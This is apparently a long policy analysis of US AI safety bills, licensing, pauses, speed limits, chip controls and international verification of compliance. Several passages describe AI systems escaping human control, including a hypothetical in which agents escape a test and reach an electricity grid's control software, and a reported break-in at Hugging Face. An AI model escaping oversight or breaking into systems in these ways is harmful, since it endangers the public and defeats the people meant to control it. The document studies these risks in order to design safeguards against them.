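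A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, formally called independent verification organisations. They would have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including those for models it uses only internally. They would report at least every six months. A verifier would lose its licence if it passed a model that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. That should discourage leniency, although the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

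Section 8 gives the Secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same scale that SB 53 uses. The model would have to contribute to the disaster by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. The Secretary can act before anyone is hurt. But the bill names no test score or capability that would trigger an order, so the Secretary has to judge each case.

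Suppose a very large developer discovers that agents running on an unreleased model have escaped a test and reached the control software of an electricity grid, but have not yet done any damage.

1. By day 3, the developer must report the loss of control to the Under Secretary, who must review the report but need not do anything further.
2. On day 9, the developer's verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by day 12.
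3. On day 14, the Secretary decides that there is no time to hear the developer first and serves a provisional order suspending all training and use of the model. It takes effect immediately and also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on this one's outputs.
4. By day 24, the developer may ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
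5. On day 59, the provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order and a full written finding. Suppose the final order comes on day 58.
6. On day 148, the final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. Breaking either order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

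This is fast for a government, but it would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about four days, unless the Secretary acted before any referral, as the bill allows. The known damage in that case was also so far below $1 billion that the Secretary might have struggled to justify an order.

### Gaps in the bill

The bill does not require the Secretary to act, even after a verifier's referral, so a Secretary who doubted the danger could leave the referral unanswered.

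Only verifiers have to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and only very large developers, probably about five companies, need a verifier. The emergency power covers every frontier developer, but if a smaller one loses control of its model, its incident report may never go beyond the Under Secretary.

Critics also complain that the bill gives the government no power to investigate. This is largely true of incidents, since the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary subpoena witnesses or demand internal documents. At first, an incident report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The complaint is less fair for very large developers, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and read the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials.

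Funding is a bigger problem. The fees that large developers pay would cover only the cost of the register, and the bill drops the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised. The June draft also protected whistleblowers, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents in confidence but give employees who did so no new protection against dismissal.

A less obvious risk is that the bill would remove existing tools. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes Section 8 as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Fable 5 in June. Companies would get better legal protection, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other agency could restrict a model on the same grounds.

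The system would also take time to build. The Secretary could use the emergency power as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. If Congress passes the bill in a year and the first licence comes three months after the rules, the verifiers would be at work about 2.75 years from now. Assuming a constant yearly chance of transformative AI and a median arrival time of two years, the emergency power has a 71% chance of being in place before transformative AI arrives, and the verifiers have a 39% chance. With a ten-year median, the chances are 93% and 83%.

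Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026, little more than a month before it expires.

### Moving resources instead of stopping

IFP's proposal for pacing also uses a threshold, but its restriction is milder. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would give it an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work. The company could serve more customers and build new applications, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Or it could do research that makes further automation safer, including work on better defences for the rest of society.

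AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent a jump as large as Claude Mythos from happening every day. Its version of pacing also costs a company less than a halt, because chips that serve customers keep earning money. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August, when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new secure environments.

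The boundaries would be hard to enforce. An experiment that teaches one model to supervise another is safety research, but it may also make the second model more capable. A company could also sell its spare computing power to a customer who used it for AI research, or spend the extra revenue on a larger training run the next year. IFP leaves open which activities to cover, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how much time policymakers would have to decide. It proposes incentives without specifying any. A small subsidy would mean little to a company that thought it was months from automating its own research.

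### Hacking and automated research compared

A commitment triggered by a dangerous capability helps only if someone can measure the capability in time, the right person decides, the response is fast enough, and competition doesn't make the company abandon the commitment. These conditions are much easier to meet for hacking than for automated research.

| | Hacking ability | Automated AI research |
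|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it in time? | Usually. Testers can give one model real flaws to find and exploit. | Poorly. A change in the pace of progress takes months to establish. |
| Who decides? | The company now; the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. | The company now. Much of the evidence is confidential. |
| How fast is the response? | OpenAI paused some work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the danger. | A company could stop a training run the same day, but might debate for months whether it had crossed the line. |
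| Does the trigger survive competition? | A short pause did in 2026. | Doubtful. Stopping means giving up the very advantage that the race is about. |

The FRONTIER Act would most improve the left-hand column. For a model that breaks into power grids, a Secretary could describe a single incident that might kill more than 50 people. Automated research doesn't kill anyone by itself, but it leaves people less time to notice and fix other dangers. By the time one of those dangers became an imminent catastrophe, the acceleration might have been under way for a year. Section 8 is therefore poorly suited to the danger that most worries people with short timelines. IFP's version of pacing targets that danger directly but gives nobody the authority to enforce it.

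## Would licensing or a pause work better in the same time?

Licensing and pauses would give officials the power that transparency laws lack, but they have to be ready in time. Before licensing can take effect, a legislature has to pass a law, an agency has to find testers, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A pause needs less administrative setup but faces much stronger political opposition.

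### What the approval proposals would do

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside Amodei's June essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see its most capable models and publish a view on whether the developer's risk assessment was right.

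Anthropic lists several options for blocking a model. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would make political favouritism harder, but it would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed.

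By October, Anthropic was showing Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster on the scale defined in SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

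OpenAI's position is less clear. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would give the order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a release under the blueprint OpenAI published in the spring.

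Two Senate bills resemble licensing but stop short of it. The first, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The model would not have to pass the tests. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) still welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation, although MIRI would like to halt frontier development altogether.

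The second bill, from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the NSA could then only offer guidance, which the developer could ignore.

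Proposals for proper approval regimes reached Congress only in the first week of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two new bills with a revised FRONTIER Act, which would no longer override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that failed federal standards.

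| Proposal | Who examines the model | Can the government refuse? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Only if the developer won't take part | The release ban doesn't |
| Warner | NSA | No | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Independent evaluators | Yes, on listed grounds | In risk reports; less clearly in the power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes | Approval is for release |
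| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most to people with short timelines. Hawley and Blumenthal define "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model to build its successor without breaking the release ban. The company would still have to hand over code and weights if the Energy Secretary asked for them, even during training. A licence that applies only to release could make matters slightly worse, because a company waiting for approval has good reason to use the model for its own research.

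### What an approval regime needs

An approval regime needs four things that a transparency law can largely do without:

- tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one
- staff who can run them
- a legal standard for how much risk is acceptable
- a way for the developer to appeal

The tests are fairly good for hacking, indirect for biological weapons and too slow for automated research.

The staff needed for independent evaluation barely exist. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature body of independent evaluators, and the Institute for Security and Technology judges that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to function "has yet to be built". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, so the White House will soon find out how many qualified auditors are available.

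In June, the government and Anthropic had no legal standard for settling their dispute over Fable 5. The government objected to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious it was and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers can find some jailbreak in almost any model, so a useful standard has to specify which jailbreaks are acceptable, based on how much skill they take and how much harm they allow. The two sides began working on a common framework only after the models were offline.

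Appeals are the easiest of the four to provide, since courts already exist and the FRONTIER Act shows how to set hearing deadlines. But a court can't review a decision sensibly until someone has written the standard.

Approval therefore depends on much of the groundwork that low-regret packages would fund. A government that passed a licensing law without that groundwork would have to either approve models it couldn't assess or refuse nearly all of them.

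### How a pause would start and end

A pause avoids most of this because officials don't have to judge each model. The best-known early proposal, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. A pause set by law would more likely limit computing power, which inspectors can estimate from chips, electricity and data-centre records.

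Other designs target a capability. Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, would lift such a ban only after there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

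Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a speed limit, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes as a required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one.

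| Design | What starts it | How officials would enforce it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium above a computing limit | A date in the law | Records from data centres and chip owners | A fixed date, unless legislators renew it |
| Ban on self-improving AI | A date in the law | Criminal penalties, with evidence from inside the company | Federal safeguards |
| Ban on superintelligence | A date in the law | Someone must recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds | Scientific consensus and public support |
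| Waiting period | Each new frontier model | Evaluators inside the company | 60 to 90 days |

Deciding when a ban should end is as difficult as starting one. A fixed end date may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. If the ban lasts until there are "federal safeguards", that could mean a serious testing regime or one weak regulation from an administration that wanted the ban gone. If it lasts until there is scientific consensus, it might never end, since a few respected researchers can withhold consensus for decades, and some supporters of a ban would be content with that.

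### What counts as self-improvement?

California's November recommendations include a power to cap self-improvement, but self-improvement is hard to define. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. Under that definition, a company could stay within the law by keeping one engineer to click "approve". A broader ban on AI that helps improve AI would outlaw how the leading companies work today, including much of their safety research, because AI already writes most of their code.

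Superintelligence is no easier to define. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would study it rather than ban it, defines it as an AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and is potentially able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A prosecutor could arguably apply all three criteria to models already on sale.

The best reply is to regulate something easier to observe. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research without defining self-improvement in the statute. Limits on growth would still be hard to enforce, given how uncertain METR's estimate for Anthropic was. Limits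 on computing power are easier to check but don't cover improvements in software, where automated research would show up first.

Amodei's waiting period is easy to measure, and it slows development proportionally more as AI speeds up. If a company takes 180 days to get from one model to the next, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to at most 270 days, cutting the pace by up to a third. If automation shrinks the cycle to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it to at most 120 days, cutting the pace by up to three-quarters. The actual slowdown could be smaller because the company can keep working with the older model while it waits. Somebody would also have to decide whether a new model that finds a bug in the training code has "improved" its successor.

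### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

Companies could in principle slow down without any law. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September 2026 and that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined him. They give two reasons for not simply agreeing to slow down. The first is the fear of losing ground to rivals, which also led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The second is antitrust law, which treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products much like an agreement to raise prices.

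The second worry became concrete on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press also reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

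Their caution is reasonable. An exemption broad enough to cover the pace of development would let the largest AI companies agree on how quickly customers get better products, and they could use meetings about safety to discuss smaller rivals. Guidance could identify activities that carry less legal risk, such as sharing incident reports and test methods. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, which probably needs a law that orders or permits it.

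Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. At the end of November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve the next. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company. The 14-day wait is a better guide to how long a company can wait and still compete. It is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and on a 180-day cycle it would slow the pace by at most 7%.

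### What strong measures would cost

If AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a six-month pause put off a cure by six months, about 300,000 more people would die, and delayed cures for other diseases would add to that number. Licensing can cause long delays too. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. AI licensing would be much quicker under any current proposal, but it could slow down over time, as drug approval did.

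A pause on training may also improve safety less than its length suggests. If companies kept building data centres during a one-year moratorium, they would end it with far more computing power and could then make a larger jump in capabilities than if they had kept training throughout. Safety researchers would have an extra year, but no newer models to study.

Both policies concentrate power. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced companies. Start-ups would be exempt until they grew large enough to compete, and would then have to pass tests designed around their rivals. An official who can refuse a licence can also punish a company for its politics or reward a friend. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained that the administration's existing oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues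 Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing law could improve on that by binding officials to published criteria, but it would also make their power permanent.

Bad rules tend to stay in force. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. An outdated threshold might therefore remain for years. The bill's programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would limit how long any rule, good or bad, could last.

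The last drawback of a pause is backlash. To most people, a successful pause looks the same as an unnecessary one, so its supporters would have trouble defending it after a year without a disaster. If Congress then repealed it in annoyance, people would take the next warning less seriously.

### The new Congress

In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone. The elections improved the odds. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports an appetite among the new members for heavy regulation. But he adds that any bill has to survive a presidential veto, and concludes that Congress should pass light regulation.

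President Trump has opposed regulation, and his administration prefers to work with the companies, as the vice president said when he presented the September accord (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord now has deadlines for auditors, control standards and board reviews, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes it as nonbinding. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Only one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors is a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have no Republican sponsors.

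Voters seem more willing than Washington to slow AI down. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That is much more encouraging for supporters of pacing than for supporters of a ban, since "slowdown" could mean anything from Anthropic's six weeks to a complete halt. The poll also doesn't show what people would give up for a slowdown. State politics suggests some caution too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank review of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice had passed.

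California may move first. Newsom's recommendations include independent testing during training and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January.

### One, two and four years

The table uses the same calculation as before, with a constant yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Each row assumes the law passes on the date given.

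| Measure and route | Years until it works | Median arrival in two years | Median arrival in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's shutdown power, by urgency statute in mid-2027 | 0.5 | 84% | 97% |
| Independent evaluators, if Congress passes Anthropic's proposal in a year | 1.5 | 59% | 90% |
| The SAFE AI Act's standards, if Congress passes it in a year | 2.5 | 42% | 84% |
| Federal licensing under a new president, passed in mid-2029 with 18 months to set up | 4 | 25% | 76% |

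Each percentage is the chance that a measure would work before transformative AI arrives if the law passed. Multiplying it by the chance that the law passes gives the overall chance. If the SAFE AI Act had a one-in-three chance of becoming law within a year, its 42% would fall to 14%.

Within one year, the realistic strong measures are emergency powers. California could create one if two-thirds of each house of its legislature voted for it. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power almost as soon as it became law, but that would require the president's signature or a good many Republican votes. Voluntary audits and waiting periods could also be working by then, but they would last only as long as the companies wanted them.

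California could pass an ordinary bill in 2027 that requires tests before and during training by the end of 2028. Federal standards could take effect barely in time for the same date if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by mid-2027, because most of its measures start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem.

Four years is long enough for a new president to take office, in January 2029, and for full licensing to be set up with trained staff and tested methods. A moratorium or a ban on superintelligence would also become politically conceivable, probably after a serious accident. In principle, a moratorium could start the day a president signed it, sooner than any licensing system could, but a president willing to sign one may be more than two years away.

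Amodei's waiting period is the strongest measure that could plausibly come sooner, because it needs neither a finished test nor a licensed tester. Congress could put it into the SAFE AI Act with immediate effect, so that some limit on automated research would apply during the 18 months when CAISI is still hiring.

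## Are one country's rules enough without international limits?

If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, the law would slow only the companies under American jurisdiction. Developers elsewhere could continue working, and a dangerous capability might arrive a little later in another country. The strength of this objection depends mainly on how far behind those developers are.

### What an eight-month lead can buy

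In August 2026, IFP estimated that American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. In September, President Trump put the lead at roughly a year, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*. Both figures are rough, partly because the leading companies keep some of their best models private.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably not much further behind. Chinese companies make the best ones and publish them quickly. One of these companies, Moonshot, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after launching the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight field a month later, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). No government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

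A country that pauses AI development alone can't delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by more than its lead. Suppose the capability is 12 months of normal work away for American companies and 20 months away for Chinese ones. If American companies pause for six months, they reach it in month 18, and the world gains six months. If they pause for 18 months, a Chinese company reaches it first, in month 20, and the world gains only eight months, the length of the American lead.

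A country can also use up its lead gradually. The table adds each waiting period in full to the same 180-day development cycle as before, assuming that rivals' pace doesn't change.

| American policy | Pace compared with before | Time until rivals catch up, with an 8-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 93% | 9 years | 28 years |
| 90-day wait for each new model | 67% | 2 years | 6 years |
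| Half speed | 50% | 16 months | 4 years |
| Full pause | 0% | 8 months | 2 years |

With the shorter lead, the total delay is eight months in every row. After two years of 90-day waits, for example, American companies would have made 16 months' worth of progress instead of 24. Someone who expects transformative AI in about two years could still support the 90-day wait without expecting China to overtake the United States first. The argument from foreign competition is therefore strong against a long pause but fairly weak against a moderate speed limit. It hardly applies to transparency laws, because sending a report to California's government doesn't make a company fall behind China.

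These sums treat Chinese progress as independent of American progress, but Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. So if American companies paused, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If they caught up with today's American models at their usual pace, in eight months, and then progressed at half speed because they had nobody to follow, they would need another 24 months to reach the dangerous capability. An American pause could then delay its first arrival by up to 20 months instead of eight. Half speed is a guess, but followers probably do slow down as they catch up.

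The lead could also grow if American companies automate their research first. If they doubled their pace, they would finish those 12 months of work in six, while Chinese companies at the old pace would still need 20. The lead would then be 14 months when it mattered most. This is a reason to save most of the slowdown until the danger is close, although a government that waits has less time to notice the danger.

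Theft could erase the whole American lead in a day. According to IFP, a well-resourced state can currently steal a model's weights, and AI companies can't prevent it. If the stolen model could automate research, a rival could use it to train the next one. An American slowdown therefore achieves little unless the companies that slow down can also keep their models secure.

### Why American rules still reach a long way

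The case for the United States acting alone is that it has the most capable systems. The models that caused the most alarm in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, Astra and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, all came from American companies. If a new kind of danger first appears in the most capable model, it will probably appear inside a company that California or Congress can regulate. A rule that prevents the first accident is useful even if it can't prevent later ones.

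Eight months can also be long enough to prepare for developers elsewhere reaching the same capability. If an American company finds that its model can break into well-protected systems, software makers can start fixing the flaws before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability. A company that works out how to keep such a model under control can publish the method before its rivals need it. This works less well for dangers without a quick fix, such as biological attacks. IFP warns that building biological defences takes longer than mounting an attack.

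Other countries are also taking some steps. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security institute, describes a Chinese standards framework with a separate tier for models near 10^26 operations, roughly the level at which American state laws begin to apply. South Korea's AI law has a similar threshold. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. The Chinese documents are frameworks rather than statutes, so they are stronger evidence that Chinese experts recognise the danger than that a Chinese company would stop.

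### How chip controls change the sum

A country that controls the supply of chips can slow its rivals as well as its own companies. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls on chipmaking equipment. American companies nevertheless have only about ten times as much to use, because Chinese companies get hold of foreign chips in four ways:

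- they buy chips that Washington has approved for sale, such as Nvidia's H200
- they smuggle better ones
- they may order chips from Taiwanese or Korean factories through companies in third countries
- they rent computing power from data centres abroad

Renting chips abroad has mattered a great deal. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in August, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that it rented through a cloud service.

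A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November aims to close this gap. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

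If chip controls halved the pace of all Chinese developers, the American lead would grow by six months in a year. Alternatively, American companies could halve their own pace and keep their current lead.

That is an optimistic reading of one company's forecast. A company that releases models half as often can still make more than half as much progress each year, and Moonshot may not lose all its access. Chinese chipmakers are also trying to fill the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

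Better software weakens chip controls over time. IFP reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the computing power can match today's best model in about a year, which is close to the estimates of the lead. IFP thinks that tighter controls on chips and equipment, combined with measures against distillation, might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. That would triple the time available for a slowdown, but the lead would still be temporary.

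Chip controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new curbs among several threats to the calm between the United States and China. IFP argues instead that a longer lead gives Washington more leverage in negotiations. So far the curbs haven't stopped the talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping met three days after the Commerce Department acted, and both called for cooperation on AI.

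### Three ways to act together

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees start from the premise that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time IFP discussed it. Besides Amodei and Clark, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and senior safety staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

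The premise is true of long slowdowns but too strong for short ones, as OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay showed. The request is also vague. As IFP points out, it could cover many different policies, and the statement gives no specific justification for its claims. This vagueness made it easier for more than a thousand people from competing companies to sign, but they may disagree once someone proposes a specific limit on the pace of AI development. The statement is also weak evidence about what Chinese developers would accept, because its most prominent signatories all work for American companies.

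MIRI has drafted a treaty that would end the race altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to apply, and would monitor many smaller ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

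The treaty needs the research ban because the compute required to train a given model keeps falling. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer could train a model with 10^24 operations in two years that would take 10^26 today, so a fixed limit would soon permit the models it was supposed to prevent. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor what a mathematician is working on. A ban on ideas would require close surveillance of researchers in every member country, which is the main objection to the treaty on its merits. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty.

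Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies that already trust one another. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety standards, track terrorists' misuse of AI together, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Over time, the benefits of membership would attract less naturally aligned countries, and ideally the whole world would join.

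This coalition is easier to start than MIRI's treaty, since much of the chip supply chain already lies in allied countries. But it leaves out China, the country whose restraint matters most. Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have strong reason to spend whatever it takes to avoid falling that far behind, and to distrust a coalition that is trying to make it happen. The Chinese government would also find membership hard to accept because of the ban on AI-powered repression. The coalition could lengthen the lead and use the extra time well, but it would still have to deal with China eventually.

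### How would each side check on the other?

Any agreement between rivals needs verification, which means each side checking that the other is keeping its word. IFP notes that in nuclear arms control, countries often wouldn't sign an agreement until they could verify it. For a limit on AI development, inspectors would need to know:

- where the other country's AI chips are, and whether it has hidden any
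- whether a data centre is training new models or serving customers
- whether a particular training run stays within the agreed limits

IFP describes four methods for the second and third of these. Meters could record a data centre's power use, and analysts would try to infer from it what kind of work the chips are doing. Security features built into the chips could prove how their owner has used them, without revealing the model or its data. Automatic spot checks could re-run a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

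Spot checks work well against large violations. Suppose a data centre's declared work divides into equal pieces, and the system re-runs 1% of them at random. If a forbidden training run takes up n pieces, the chance of checking at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^n

A run of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of being checked, while a run of 30 has a 26% chance. Spot checks could therefore help enforce a ban on huge training runs, but not a ban on the small experiments that researchers or AI systems use to test new ideas.

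The AI inspector is more awkward because both countries would have to trust the same system with their most valuable secrets, at a time when companies struggle to monitor their own models. Chinese and American officials would be unlikely to accept each other's models for the job.

None of these methods is ready. IFP reports that "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide, and calls that count optimistic. Researchers also need a cluster of chips to build prototypes and test them by attacking them. A suitable cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than most university laboratories can afford.

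The technical literature gives some grounds for optimism about the longer term. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Brundage and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they add that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

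Meters don't help if inspectors don't know a data centre exists, so IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones with satellite images, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city and gives off a great deal of heat. Smaller ones are easier to hide, and they will matter more as training becomes more efficient.

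Governments may be able to verify a full pause sooner than a moderate speed limit on AI development. An inspector can tell whether a data centre has shut down, but would struggle to tell whether it is training models at full speed or at two-thirds of the usual pace. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Anyone who prefers a moderate limit to a halt therefore has particular reason to support verification research.

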